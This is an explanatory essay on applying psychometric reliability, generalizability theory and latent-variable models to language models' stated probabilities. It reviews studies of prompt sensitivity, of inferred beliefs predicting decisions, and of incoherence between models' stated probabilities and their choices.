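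People with opinions can have the same true score. Someone who is deeply torn over public housing, and picks each side half the time, also scores .5. So does Achen's voter who wants private electricity companies and public housing, if the question brings each to mind equally often. All three have the same error variance, .25, so we can't tell them apart by either number.

Even a highly reliable score need not represent a considered attitude. Suppose everyone in a population answers policy questions by tossing a coin, without considering the policies, and each person keeps the same coin for life. Half the coins give a favourable answer 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time. The true scores are .9 and .1, with a variance of .16, and the variance of the answers is .25. The reliability of one question is therefore .64, and the reliability of a ten-question average is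 about .95. By the usual standards, these people have highly stable attitudes.

### Why reliability describes a population

Reliability depends on differences between people's true scores. One person has only one true score on a question, so it makes no sense to ask how reliable Henry is. He does have an error variance, which measures how widely his answers scatter.

The same person can also belong to populations with very different reliabilities, because reliability rises with the spread of opinion. Suppose everyone's answers, including Carla's, have an error variance of 1. If she moves from a country where positions have a variance of 1 to one where they have a variance of 4, her population's reliability rises from .50 to .80, but her answers vary as much as they did before.

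The probabilities in these models are ambiguous in a related way. Suppose a model assigns people who are slightly right of centre a .7 probability of opposing a tax rise. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden distinguish two interpretations of such a probability in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003). On the first, each of these people would oppose the tax rise in about seven out of ten memory-wiped repetitions. On the second, 70 percent of them would always oppose it and 30 percent would always support it.

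A single survey would give the same results in both cases. Repeated interviews help distinguish them, because the people who always support the tax rise would do so again, and Lauderdale and colleagues would count their view as a stable issue-specific opinion. But a strict test requires independent repetitions, and real interviews never provide them because people remember earlier answers and may change their minds. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that the standard model has "virtually nothing to say about characteristics of individuals".

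### Causes, summaries and useful fictions

Borsboom and colleagues nevertheless argue that latent variables, the unobserved quantities that these models infer from patterns of answers, are hard to justify unless they stand for something real. On this realist reading, a broad leaning exists whether or not anyone asks about it, and differences in leaning cause differences in answers. Unlike the definition of a true score, a model with one such cause can be wrong, because it implies that answers to different questions are unrelated among people with the same leaning.

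An average, by contrast, is calculated from the answers. If Ellen changes her mind about taxes, her average changes, but nobody could change her mind by altering her average. Borsboom (2006) makes the same point about principal components, which are weighted sums that researchers choose to capture as much of the variation in the answers as possible. The answers determine these scores, so the scores cannot explain the answers. Freeder and colleagues built their issue scales with a method of this kind. Their scales may well track a real leaning, but calculating a scale is not evidence that such a leaning exists.

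Even a real common cause of people's answers need not be a leaning in anyone's mind. Imagine a town with two newspapers, one left-wing and one right-wing, whose readers memorise their paper's position on each issue separately. A single latent variable would explain the correlations between the townspeople's answers very well, and it would correspond to a real difference in which paper they read. But each reader would have separate opinions, with no general outlook connecting them.

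Fowler and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Alexander Coppock and Donald Green in which changing people's position on one issue did not consistently affect their positions on related ones. This result does not show whether people have a general leaning or a collection of separate opinions. Separate opinions would produce it, but so would a general leaning that causes each position, because changing an effect does not change its cause. A better experiment would try to change the leaning itself and see whether positions on many issues moved together.

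Some researchers see no need to settle what the score represents. On the operationalist view that Peterson describes in *Methodological empiricism*, a latent trait exists only through the equations that define it. A more common view, instrumentalism, is that a score is worth using if it predicts something, whether or not it corresponds to a state of the person. Fowler and colleagues come close to this view. They doubt that anyone answers policy questions by consulting an ideological score, but think that treating people as if they had one may be the best way to predict their answers.

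Some researchers also defend simple totals on practical grounds. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024), in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, point out that under many common models, people with higher totals tend to have higher positions on the latent variable. A researcher can then rank people by their totals without estimating the latent variable directly. But this works only if the model fits, and a model with a single left-right dimension does not fit Ellen.

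An instrumentalist can therefore reject Ellen's average without asking what is in her mind, because the average predicts neither of her answers. The people with biased coins are a harder case because their scores predict their answers very well, so an instrumentalist has no obvious reason to deny that they have attitudes. A realist would first ask what produces the answers, and would not count the result of a coin flip as an opinion, however reliably the coin landed on one side.

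## Carrying the model over to language models' probabilities

Lord and Novick define a true score using repeated measurements of a person whose memory is wiped after each one. Researchers can't do this with people, but they can easily do the equivalent with a language model, because a new conversation normally carries nothing over from the last one. They can ask a model for the probability of rain tomorrow in a hundred separate conversations and see how much its answers vary.

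### Respondents, questions and interviews

The natural translation treats the language model as the respondent. The item is a proposition in a particular wording, the occasion is a run (one fresh submission of the prompt), and the error is the difference between one stated probability and the model's average over wordings and runs. Reliability depends on differences between true scores. In a survey, these are differences between respondents, but a study of a single model has only one respondent, so the differences are between propositions. Propositions therefore take the place of people in the formulas.

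| Survey of people | One model, many propositions | Several models compared |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Proposition | Model |
| Question | Wording | Proposition in a particular wording |
| Interview | Run | Run |
| Person's true score | Model's average answer about that proposition | That model's average answer over all the propositions |

For a language model, the equivalent of a survey answer is the probability that the model states. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, treats this number and the probabilities the model assigns to its words as separate measurements and doesn't assume that they agree.

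Runs resemble interviews only roughly. Averaging them assumes that they come from one unchanging distribution, but *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) warns that a model's performance may vary with the time of the query. Runs can also be too similar. Anand (2026) found in *Ask Which, Not How Good* that 99.8 percent of repeated requests initially returned a stored copy of an earlier response, which made the sampling noise look like zero. Messing (2026) notes in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that setting the temperature to zero similarly hides noise.

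### Telling propositions apart and telling models apart

A score's reliability depends on what the score is meant to tell apart, which is called the object of measurement. Suppose the error in a set of scores has a variance of .04. If the researcher wants to tell propositions apart, and a model's true scores have a variance of 4 across them because the list runs from near-certainties to long shots, the reliability is 4/4.04, or .99. If the researcher instead wants to tell models apart, and their true scores have a variance of only .1, the same error gives a reliability of .1/.14, or .71.

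The answers are equally precise in both cases, just as Carla's were in both countries. Anyone can raise the first figure by adding propositions such as "the sun will rise tomorrow", so a reliability of .99 across propositions doesn't mean the model's answer about any one of them is accurate to within a point or two.

*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) reports the reliability of a model's forecasts across cases. The model made three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses, from identical input each time, and differences between the responses accounted for about 96 percent of the variance. This is good evidence that three forecasts were enough to average out the sampling noise, but it doesn't show what a reworded prompt would have produced or how well such forecasts would distinguish one model from another.

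### The equation in log-odds

Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so an answer near either limit can't be off by much in that direction. Achen faced the same problem with five-point scales. A common remedy is to convert each probability p to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 – p), which has no upper or lower limit. A probability of .5 becomes 0, .73 becomes 1 and .88 becomes 2. An error of +.5 in log-odds moves a probability of .50 to .62 but moves .95 only to .97.

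Sampling noise seems to follow roughly this pattern. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which repeated token probabilities varied most in the middle of the scale, with the spread falling towards 0 and 1 along an approximately quadratic curve. Noise of constant size in log-odds would produce a similar curve.

On this scale, the measurement-error model becomes

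answer = credence + general effect of the wording + effect of that wording on that proposition + sampling noise.

Suppose a model's credence in rain is 1.4 in log-odds, or .80. A wording that begins "How confident are you that…" raises all its answers by .3 and has an additional effect on its answer about rain, lowering it by .6. Sampling noise adds .1. The total is 1.2, so the model states a probability of .77.

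The last three terms average to zero over all wordings and runs, so the first term is a true score. The claim that it is also a credence is a hypothesis, since even Henry, who tossed coins, had a true score.

Answers of 0 and 100 percent have infinite log-odds, so researchers have to replace them with less extreme values. The choice of value matters, because treating 100 percent as .99 gives log-odds of 4.6, while treating it as .999 gives 6.9.

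### What averaging removes

Classical test theory puts everything except the true score into a single error term. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides that error by source so that researchers can see which kind of repetition would reduce it. Each source, such as the wording or the run, is called a facet.

A typical study might put 50 propositions to a model in each of ten wordings and run every combination five times. The scatter among the five runs of one combination gives the sampling variance. If a wording raises the answers to all 50 propositions, it has a general effect. If it raises some and lowers others, those departures make up the wording-by-proposition variance. Once researchers have these estimates, they can predict the error of any other design by dividing each variance by the number of conditions that the design averages over. With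 W wordings and R runs of each,

error variance = wording-by-proposition variance / W + sampling variance / (W × R).

Suppose the wording-by-proposition variance is .4 and the sampling variance is .2. The following designs all use 100 runs per proposition:

| Design | Error from wording | Error from sampling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording, 100 runs | .400 | .002 | .402 |
| Ten wordings, ten runs each | .040 | .002 | .042 |
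| 100 wordings, one run each | .004 | .002 | .006 |

In the first design, the error has a standard deviation of .63, so a credence of .50 could easily come out as .35 or .65. More runs would not reduce this error. In the second, the standard deviation is about .2, and the same credence would usually come out between .45 and .55.

Using a new wording for every run gives the best average, but makes it impossible to separate wording effects from sampling noise. *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025) ran each of 15 variations of a prompt once, and therefore treats its reliabilities as lower bounds.

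The table leaves out the general effect of the wording, which counts as error for some purposes but not others. In the formulas in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), relative error includes only effects that differ between the objects of measurement, while absolute error also includes effects that move them all together. Someone who wants to rank propositions from least to most likely can ignore a wording that raises every answer by .3. But a credence of .7 is a level rather than a rank, so absolute error matters here. If the general effect has a variance of .3, using ten wordings reduces it to .03, and the total for the second design rises from .042 to .072. Asking about more propositions would not reduce it. Li and Ni (2026) make the same point in *Measured or Real?* about benchmark scores, where a wording that makes every question easier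 shifts the total however many questions there are.

With the same variances, rerunning a prompt gives a higher reliability than rewording it. If the variance across propositions is 4, two runs of one wording correlate at 4.4/4.6, or .96, because the wording's particular effect on each proposition is the same in both runs and is counted as part of the true score. Answers to two different wordings correlate at 4/4.6, or .87. Averaging 100 runs of each wording raises the first correlation almost to 1, but the second only to .91.

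Comparisons between models have a similar limit. If models react differently to a wording, that difference adds error to the comparison. Anand derives the resulting ceiling on reliability for benchmarks in which one language model grades others. With a single grader, reliability levels off below 1 however many questions the benchmark contains, because adding questions does not reduce the grader's bias towards particular models.

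*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found an extreme case in measurements made with probes, which are detectors fitted to a model's internal activity. The model accounted for only .8 percent of the variance, and the reliability was .018. Adding unlimited test items would have raised the reliability to .021, while varying the text around the items without limit would have raised it to .541.

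### The average depends on the scale

Suppose a model answers .9 to one wording and .5 to another. Averaging the two probabilities gives .70. Averaging their log-odds, 2.2 and 0, gives 1.1, which converts back to a probability of .75. The difference is larger for answers of .99 and .5, where averaging the probabilities gives .75 and averaging the log-odds gives .91.

If half of all wordings produce .9 and the other half .5, averaging the probabilities gives .70, while averaging the log-odds and converting back gives .75. More runs will not close this gap. The true score is an average on some scale, so a model has one true score in probabilities and a different one in log-odds.

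Averaging log-odds suits errors that shrink near 0 and 1, as sampling noise appears to, while averaging probabilities keeps the results consistent with one another. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win, and a model gives them probabilities of .9, .05 and .05 under one wording and .5, .25 and .25 under another. Averaging the probabilities gives .70, .15 and .15, which add up to 1. Averaging the log-odds gives .75, .12 and .12, which add up to about .98. The two averages for the first candidate differ by five points, which is small compared with the 40 points between the original answers, but anyone who attributes a precise credence to a model has to choose a scale first.

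### Rerunning and rewording in practice

In psychology, test-retest reliability is the agreement between answers when the same question is repeated, and parallel-forms reliability is the agreement between answers to equivalent versions of a question. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) asks for evidence of both before researchers make claims about a model's psychological properties.

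The first is often much easier to achieve. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a model graded 20 responses twice and gave the same scores both times. The coefficient was therefore perfect, and would have been however badly the model graded. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), models were shown a sequence of images and scored the progress towards carrying out an instruction. The scores had an average standard deviation of .09 over ten identical requests and .52 over paraphrases of the instruction.

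For stated probabilities, the difference depends more on the model. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) compared a standard prompt with one that also told the model how its answers would be scored. With a Llama model, repeated answers to the standard prompt had a standard deviation of .10, while the typical difference between the two prompts was .22. Two runs of the same prompt would typically differ by only about .14, so sampling noise cannot account for the full .22. With GPT and DeepSeek models, the difference between the prompts was .07 to .11, about the same as the standard deviation of repeated answers or a little less.

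*Look It Up* (2025) used two equivalent requests to ask GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence in answers to 100 questions, and the two sets of ratings correlated at .84 to .88. If the two requests are equally reliable, that correlation estimates the reliability of a single request. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an average over ten such requests would then have a reliability of about .98. One request could still have produced consistently higher ratings than the other, because a correlation doesn't measure differences in average rating.

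When the prompt changes, the model may also change its answer to the underlying question, and then it is rating its confidence in a different answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) points out that most studies do not separate this from a change in confidence in the same answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) held the answer fixed and still found that the prompt alone moved between 4 and 9 percent of answers across a confidence threshold of .8. That share is modest, but someone who acts only on answers above .8 would have acted differently in those cases.

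Some recent models are barely affected by wording, at least on one kind of task. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a fixed payment and an even chance of winning 20 game tokens or nothing. They varied the payment to find the amount at which each model was indifferent, repeated every choice 50 times, and then tried 37 rephrasings and 31 versions with an added sentence. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the indifference point had a standard deviation of .03 tokens over repeated runs, and it did not move at all across the four fifths of rephrasings that varied least. For Claude Opus 5, the standard deviation was .31, and the same set of rephrasings moved the point by up to .86. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but the figures measure spread, so larger ones mean less stability.)

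Mikaelson and colleagues attribute newer models' steadiness to their calculating the expected payoff more often. The prompt contains everything that calculation needs, and any wording that preserves the numbers leads to the same result. Most propositions about the world have no such formula, so this stability may not extend to them.

### One decomposition

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, applied generalizability theory to preferences rather than probabilities, but a study of credences would need the same design. Hung put 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or the loss of memory between conversations, to eight models through five instruments, with five runs of each combination. One instrument asked the model to choose between two outcomes, another asked for the rate at which it would trade one for the other, and a third asked it to predict its own choice. The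 other two raised a stated cost until the model stopped accepting it. Three models gave too few usable answers, so the variance decomposition covers the other five.

The models ranked the outcomes differently. Of the variance in these differences, 12.4 percent was consistent across the instruments Hung used, and 87.6 percent depended on the instrument. In simulations with no instrument effect, the instrument-dependent share exceeded 36.5 percent only one time in 20. In the actual data, it stayed between 78 and 93 percent when any one model or instrument was left out.

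A model's ranking, when averaged over the five instruments, had a reliability of .348, and Hung calculates that reaching .80 would take about 38 instruments. Even with unlimited runs of the same five instruments, the two shares imply a reliability of .124/(.124 + .876/5), or .41.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of wording alone. A forced choice and an exchange rate are different tasks, and a model might have a definite answer to each without the two matching. According to Messing, researchers should average over prompts only if the prompts measure the same thing, which means keeping the task, content, answer format and amount of reasoning constant. Hung's instruments differ in task and answer format, so the 87.6 percent combines the effects of wording with real differences between kinds of question.

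### Errors that every wording shares

If every wording raises the answer about one proposition by .5, this .5 does not average out and becomes part of the equation's credence term. A response bias, such as a preference for high numbers, can have this effect whenever all the wordings ask for a number, and so can the answer format. A hundred paraphrases of a request for a number from 0 to 100 would all share any effect peculiar to that format. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of asking for confidence and concluded that the results varied too much between formats to count as one stable quantity. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) avoids relying on one format by inferring a single belief from many kinds of output.

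Repeated runs of one prompt share even more error. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models classify each item in a test set ten times and found that their errors on an item correlated at between .50 and .93. At those correlations, ten classifications contain as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would contain no more than two independent ones.

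Whether a shared error is a fault in the measurement depends on what the researcher wants to measure. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* examined nine wrong answers from a DeepSeek model. For four of them, including one about a boxer, three further samples all repeated the wrong answer. Averaging would not remove the error for a researcher who wants the truth about the boxer, but it may not be an error at all if the researcher wants the model's credence, since people also hold false beliefs with confidence. Comparing answers with the facts therefore cannot settle how well they measure a credence.

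### Which wordings the average is about

An average over ten wordings estimates the average over the larger population of wordings they were drawn from, and the researcher has to say what that population is. Survey researchers face the same choice when they draw questions from a pool, but the possible prompts are far more varied. The population might be every neutral paraphrase in English, or the prompts users actually write, which include leading questions and spelling mistakes.

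Li and Ni propose deciding before the analysis which prompt features to average over. An average can include variations that a report would never mention, such as the exact phrasing of the instructions, if they are interchangeable. If a feature defines the result, each of its settings should be analyzed separately. In their data, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no worked examples and lost by 16.6 when it contained two. Averaging the two settings puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and conceals the reversal.

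For credences, the obvious rule is to average over wordings that convey the same information, since switching between them should not change what a reasonable person believes. Dixon adopts this rule and fixes the set of wordings in advance, without claiming to recover a model's "true belief". The rule is hard to apply when it is unclear whether two wordings convey the same information. Some of the sentences that Mikaelson and colleagues added to their prompts, such as a statement that a financial adviser would review the answer, might reasonably affect a cautious person's choice. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) deals with this by giving the alternative versions to people as well, so that researchers can compare a model's inconsistency with people's.

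The choice of which population of wordings to average over can matter more than the remaining error. Suppose a model answers .50 to neutral wordings and .88 to leading ones, such as "Isn't it likely that…". If one wording in ten is leading, the average in log-odds is .2, a probability of .55. If half are leading, the average is 1, a probability of .73. With enough wordings, researchers could estimate either figure to three decimal places.

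## Whether one inferred belief predicts a model's many answers

An average over many wordings can be very precise and still be unrelated to anything else the model does. A harder test is whether a number inferred from some of a model's answers predicts the others. Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran this test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* on nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to the far more capable GPT-5.6 Terra. They call the inferred number a latent belief and estimate one for every case they put to a model.

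### Sixteen answers to each case

Each of the three domains had 500 cases. In the medical domain, each case was a patient from an American health survey, described by age, weight, smoking and similar facts, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second domain, each case was a transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown was whether a particular player was one. In the third, each case was a pair of conditions from a social science experiment, and the unknown was whether the first condition produced a higher average response than the second.

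Each model answered 16 prompts about each case. Three asked for a judgement of probability: a number from 0 to 1, a choice between five options from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice between five ranges of probability. The other 13 asked for yes-or-no decisions. One of these gave no guidance and simply asked, for instance, whether to recommend screening the patient. The remaining 12 came in matched sets of three:

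| Screen if the probability is at least | Accept a bet on kidney disease that | Screen, if missing a sick patient costs |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | wins 2 points or loses 1 | 2 times as much as a needless screening |
| 20% | wins 4 points or loses 1 | 4 times as much |
| 10% | wins 9 points or loses 1 | 9 times as much |
| 5% | wins 19 points or loses 1 | 19 times as much |

The prompts in each row call for the same decision from anyone who wants the best average result. If p is the probability of kidney disease, a bet on it that wins 2 points or loses 1 gains an average of 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points, which is positive when p is above one third.

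### How choices depend on the latent belief

Smolin and Wilder assume that a single latent belief z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For each yes-or-no decision,

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z.

The intercept α and the slope β depend on the prompt but not on the case. The slope must be positive, so a higher latent belief makes the model more likely to act. The stated number follows a beta distribution with parameters zφ and (1 – z)φ. Its mean is z, which puts z on the same scale as the model's stated probabilities, and a larger φ keeps the reports closer to z. The two five-option answers work like the decisions, but with four cut-points instead of one.

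Without restrictions like these, one number could reproduce any behaviour, because someone could store a model's 13 decisions as ones and zeros in the decimal places of z. Curves that can only rise cannot recover decisions stored this way. The equations also make the 16 answers independent once z is fixed, so any correlation between two answers has to come through z. If some other influence made the bets agree with one another, the predictions would be less accurate.

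Suppose the screening prompt has an intercept of 1.386 and a slope of 2. A latent belief of one third has log-odds of –.693, so the sum is 1.386 – 1.386, or 0, and the model recommends screening half the time. A latent belief of one half has log-odds of 0, which leaves only the intercept, and log-odds of 1.386 correspond to a probability of .80. The model's decision threshold on this prompt is therefore one third. The slope determines how sharply its behaviour changes around that point, as these invented curves with the same threshold show:

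| Latent belief | Chance of acting, slope .5 | Slope 2 | Slope 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | .32 | .05 | .00 |
| .20 | .41 | .20 | .00 |
| .33 | .50 | .50 | .50 |
| .50 | .59 | .80 | 1.00 |
| .80 | .74 | .98 | 1.00 |

In practice, weak models' curves rise but are shallow and noisy. Strong models' curves are closer to a step, because these models nearly always decline below the threshold and act above it.

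### Predicting the held-out answers

Smolin and Wilder fitted the curves on about four fifths of the cases. For the remaining fifth, they kept the curves fixed and inferred z from the three probability judgements to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions to predict the judgements.

The inference uses Bayes' theorem. Suppose a patient's z can only be .2 or .5, with equal probability, and two prompts both have the curve with slope 2. The probability that the model says yes to both is .8 × .8, or .64, when z is .5, and .2 × .2, or .04, when z is .2. If it does say yes to both, the probability that z is .5 becomes .64/.68, or .94. The predicted chance of a yes to a third prompt of this kind is then .94 × .8 + .06 × .2, or .76. This method combines answers, as averaging them into a scale does, but gives more weight to prompts with steep curves.

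The main measure of success is concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score .5. Highly capable models scored about .8 to .95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variance in their answers. Weak models scored much lower, and scores generally rose with capability. The test may have overstated the scores of some of the weaker models, because it used only cases in which all 16 answers were readable. Llama 3.1 70B met that condition in only 63 percent of the Werewolf cases.

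These scores measure how well z distinguishes between cases, not between models. Some of that success may come from facts in the prompt that any competent reader would notice, such as the patient's age, so it is unclear how much z reflects the model itself.

Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two latent numbers instead of one and, separately, letting the curves bend. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions. A second number would have helped if, for instance, something unrelated to a model's estimate of how ill patients were had made it less likely to act on some of them. (An effect that was the same for every patient would show up in the intercepts.) A second dimension did explain more of people's answers in the survey data of Lauderdale and colleagues, but their questions covered many different issues. Each set of 16 prompts is about one proposition, so a single dimension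 can account for the answers much more easily.

### Predicting unfamiliar decisions

The test so far predicts familiar kinds of decision about new cases. To predict an unfamiliar kind, Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate curves with one equation for all the matched prompts:

log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of z – log-odds of τ),

where τ is the threshold that the instructions imply. With α at 0 and β at 2, a model whose latent belief is one third will act half the time if the instructions imply a threshold of one third, and 80 percent of the time if they imply a threshold of 20 percent.

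They fitted this equation to two of the three framings (thresholds, bets and error costs) and predicted decisions in the third. They also fitted it to two domains and predicted decisions in the third, then changed both framing and domain at once. For the most capable models, concordance stayed close to 1 and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variance. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate than before.

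This is better evidence for a latent belief than the first test. Ansolabehere and colleagues showed that issue scales predict votes, but they had to estimate the strength of the relationship from the votes themselves. Here the equation was not fitted to any bets, yet given the probability implied by the model's other answers, it predicts which bets the model will accept.

### One stated probability against fifteen answers

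A researcher may not need all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder compared predictions from the stated number alone with predictions from every answer except the target, and measured how far the concordance of each exceeded the chance level of .5. If all the other answers gave a concordance of .94 and the stated number alone gave .90, the number would account for .40/.44, or 91 percent, of the above-chance performance. The actual share was over 90 percent for the best models and considerably lower for weak ones.

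Ansolabehere and colleagues, by contrast, nearly doubled the correlation between survey waves by averaging 23 economic questions instead of using one. The two measures are not directly comparable, but averaging clearly helps much less with a strong model that reasons before stating a probability, as these models did.

If a model always stated half its credence, its reports would rank patients perfectly but be too low. Smolin and Wilder therefore compared the threshold in each prompt's instructions with the threshold on the fitted curve. Weaker models often departed from the instructions, by amounts that varied with the framing. Many required a higher latent belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. This may reflect risk aversion, so it need not be irrational. These framing effects were largely absent in the strongest model.

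A weaker model's answers can seem contradictory and still depend on one latent belief. Suppose the model states a probability of 60 percent but declines a bet that pays 2 to 1, which is worth taking at any probability above one third. If it accepts such bets only when its latent belief exceeds 70 percent, both answers depend on that one belief. Smolin and Wilder conclude that even less capable models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, though not necessarily in the form of probabilities. Achen made a similar argument about vague response categories. That argument works better for language models of middling ability than for the weakest ones, whose inferred beliefs predict little of what they do.

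### Beliefs that depend on the reasoning

Smolin and Wilder found structure in much of the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt, which the equation in the previous section counts as sampling noise. They asked Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 to reason about each case without requiring a number, and collected five separate pieces of reasoning from each model. They then had the model continue from each piece five times and state a probability. With 30 cases per domain, this gave 750 reports for each model in each domain.

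About half the variation in the reports on a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, and the rest came from differences among reports that followed the same piece. The variation between pieces of reasoning resembles the views that survey respondents sincerely hold on the day of an interview and later drop. It counts as error if a researcher wants the model's average credence over all runs, but not if the researcher wants to know what the model has concluded in this conversation.

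The distinction affects how to collect reports for averaging. If reports on a case have a variance of v, the average of five reports that continue from one piece of reasoning has a variance of .5v + .5v/5, or .6v, around the model's overall mean. The average of five reports that each start afresh has a variance of .2v.

A second experiment collected 20 pieces of reasoning per case and put all 16 prompts to the model after each. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped to predict answers that followed another, so runs of the same model tend to share beliefs. Predictions were generally better, and sometimes much better, when both sets of answers followed the same piece. So knowing the credence a model has reached in a conversation, and not only its average, generally helps to predict what it will do next there. But Smolin and Wilder ran these experiments on only two models, neither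 among the strongest. The figure of one half is also a share of the variation within a case, and that variation could be small.

### Probabilities that do not fit together

All 16 prompts concern the same proposition. Credences are also supposed to be consistent across propositions. For example, the probabilities of rain and of no rain should add up to 1. Smolin and Wilder did not test this, and other researchers have found that models often fail such tests.

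An early example is the work of Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2. They asked for the probabilities of 24 pairs of events, such as cold and rainy weather, and of combinations of the two. By the rules of probability,

P(A) + P(B and not A) – P(A or B) = 0.

The models' answers violated this rule and similar ones in much the same pattern as people's answers do. Larger models came closer to satisfying the rules, but none satisfied them perfectly.

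Zhu and Griffiths argue that a coherent set of probabilities could lie behind these incoherent answers. In the account they favour, the respondent in effect draws N samples from an underlying probability θ and combines them with a prior expectation centred on one half. The average report is then

N/(N + 2b) × θ + b/(N + 2b),

where b is the strength of the prior. With N at 8 and b at 1, this is .8θ + .1. If the underlying probabilities are .5 for A, .2 for B without A, and .7 for either, they obey the rule exactly. The reports are .5, .26 and .66, which miss it by .10. More runs would not remove this discrepancy, because every report is pulled towards .5 in the same way.

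The reports in this example still rise with θ, so they could pass a test that only requires answers to rise together. Incoherence of this kind is therefore compatible with a latent belief, but it is not evidence for one, since a model with no views about the weather that answered .5 to every question would also break the rule in the same direction, by .50.

Coherent answers are weaker evidence of stable credences when the model can see its earlier answers, because it can calculate later ones from them. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked about related future events both in separate conversations and within a single one, and they treat coherence within a single conversation as the weaker requirement.

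A related requirement is that a model's probabilities change with evidence as Bayes' theorem prescribes. If a model gives a diagnosis a probability of .5 and considers a positive test four times as likely if the diagnosis is right than if it is wrong, a positive test should raise the probability to .8. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of having models take in evidence by measuring the deviation from such an update, which they call the information processing gap. According to Filbry and colleagues, the benchmark came from the model's own stated priors and likelihoods over four fixed hypotheses. Some methods produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb.

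The rule of thumb often led to better results on the task than exact Bayesian calculation did. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is faulty. So when a model's updated probability differs from the calculated one, the error may be in the stated prior or likelihoods rather than in the updated probability. These results are consistent with the findings of Smolin and Wilder, who never asked a model to update on new evidence. A model could have a definite credence both before and after seeing a test result and still have updated by the wrong amount.

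Models update better when they can reason and use tools. Filbry and colleagues found that models generally violated Bayes' rule without reasoning, but that modern reasoning models could compute the exact answer when the problem supplied a prior and the necessary probabilities. This shows that the models can calculate, but it is weaker evidence about how they handle propositions for which nobody has supplied the numbers.

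### Stated probabilities and choices

The studies that compare models' statements with their choices come closer to contradicting Smolin and Wilder. Wilder also co-authored one of them, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, which tested four models on four medical diagnosis tasks. Each model stated the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

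If the stated probability contains all the model's information about the patient's condition, adding the choice should not help predict who is ill. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though mostly by a small margin. Adding the choice to the stated probability reduced the prediction error by an average of 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout and by 5 or 6 percent for the other three models. For two of those three, the average could plausibly be zero.

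Measurement error alone could produce such failures. Suppose a model has an accurate credence of .2 for each of 50 patients and .6 for each of another 50, but reports .4 for all of them. It diagnoses only the second group. Of the 50 it diagnoses, 30 are ill, compared with 10 of the others, so its decisions provide much information about who is ill that its reports lack, even though both are based on the same credence for each patient. A test can correct for this by conditioning on a better estimate of the credence than a single report. When Smolin and Wilder did this with z, the most capable models' decisions provided very little additional information about the truth, less than 5 percent in relative terms. That test was somewhat easier to pass because their estimate of z drew on all 16 answers, including the decision they were testing.

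The earlier study also tested whether choices moved in the right direction as stated probabilities rose. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations. The results for six others were compatible with either a steady rise or no steady rise, and one, Llama on fever in children, went the wrong way. Passing both tests would show only that a model's choices look like those of someone who holds the belief it states, not that the model holds it. Models that did well on these tests did not always give coherent probabilities. For example, the probability of illness should equal the average of the probabilities for each subgroup, weighted by the patient's chance of belonging to it, but the models often missed this by a wide margin.

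Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found much larger gaps. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probabilities of future events, then had them bet up to $100 at prediction-market odds. Nearly all the models bet on the right side in a warm-up with a fair coin, so they understood the task. But each model bet on the side favoured by its stated probability at most 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side more than half the time.

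The betting prompt gave the market's probability, which the first prompt had not, but taking it into account cannot explain a bet on the wrong side. A sensible forecaster who thinks an event 80 percent likely might move part of the way towards a market price of 40 percent, but would still think the event more than 40 percent likely and should still bet on it.

The bets themselves were consistent. When Pal and colleagues told the models to maximise a different function of their winnings, the sides they chose correlated at about .9 with their earlier choices. This consistency might have come from a belief poorly measured by the stated probabilities, but a habit such as always backing the less likely outcome would also have produced it.

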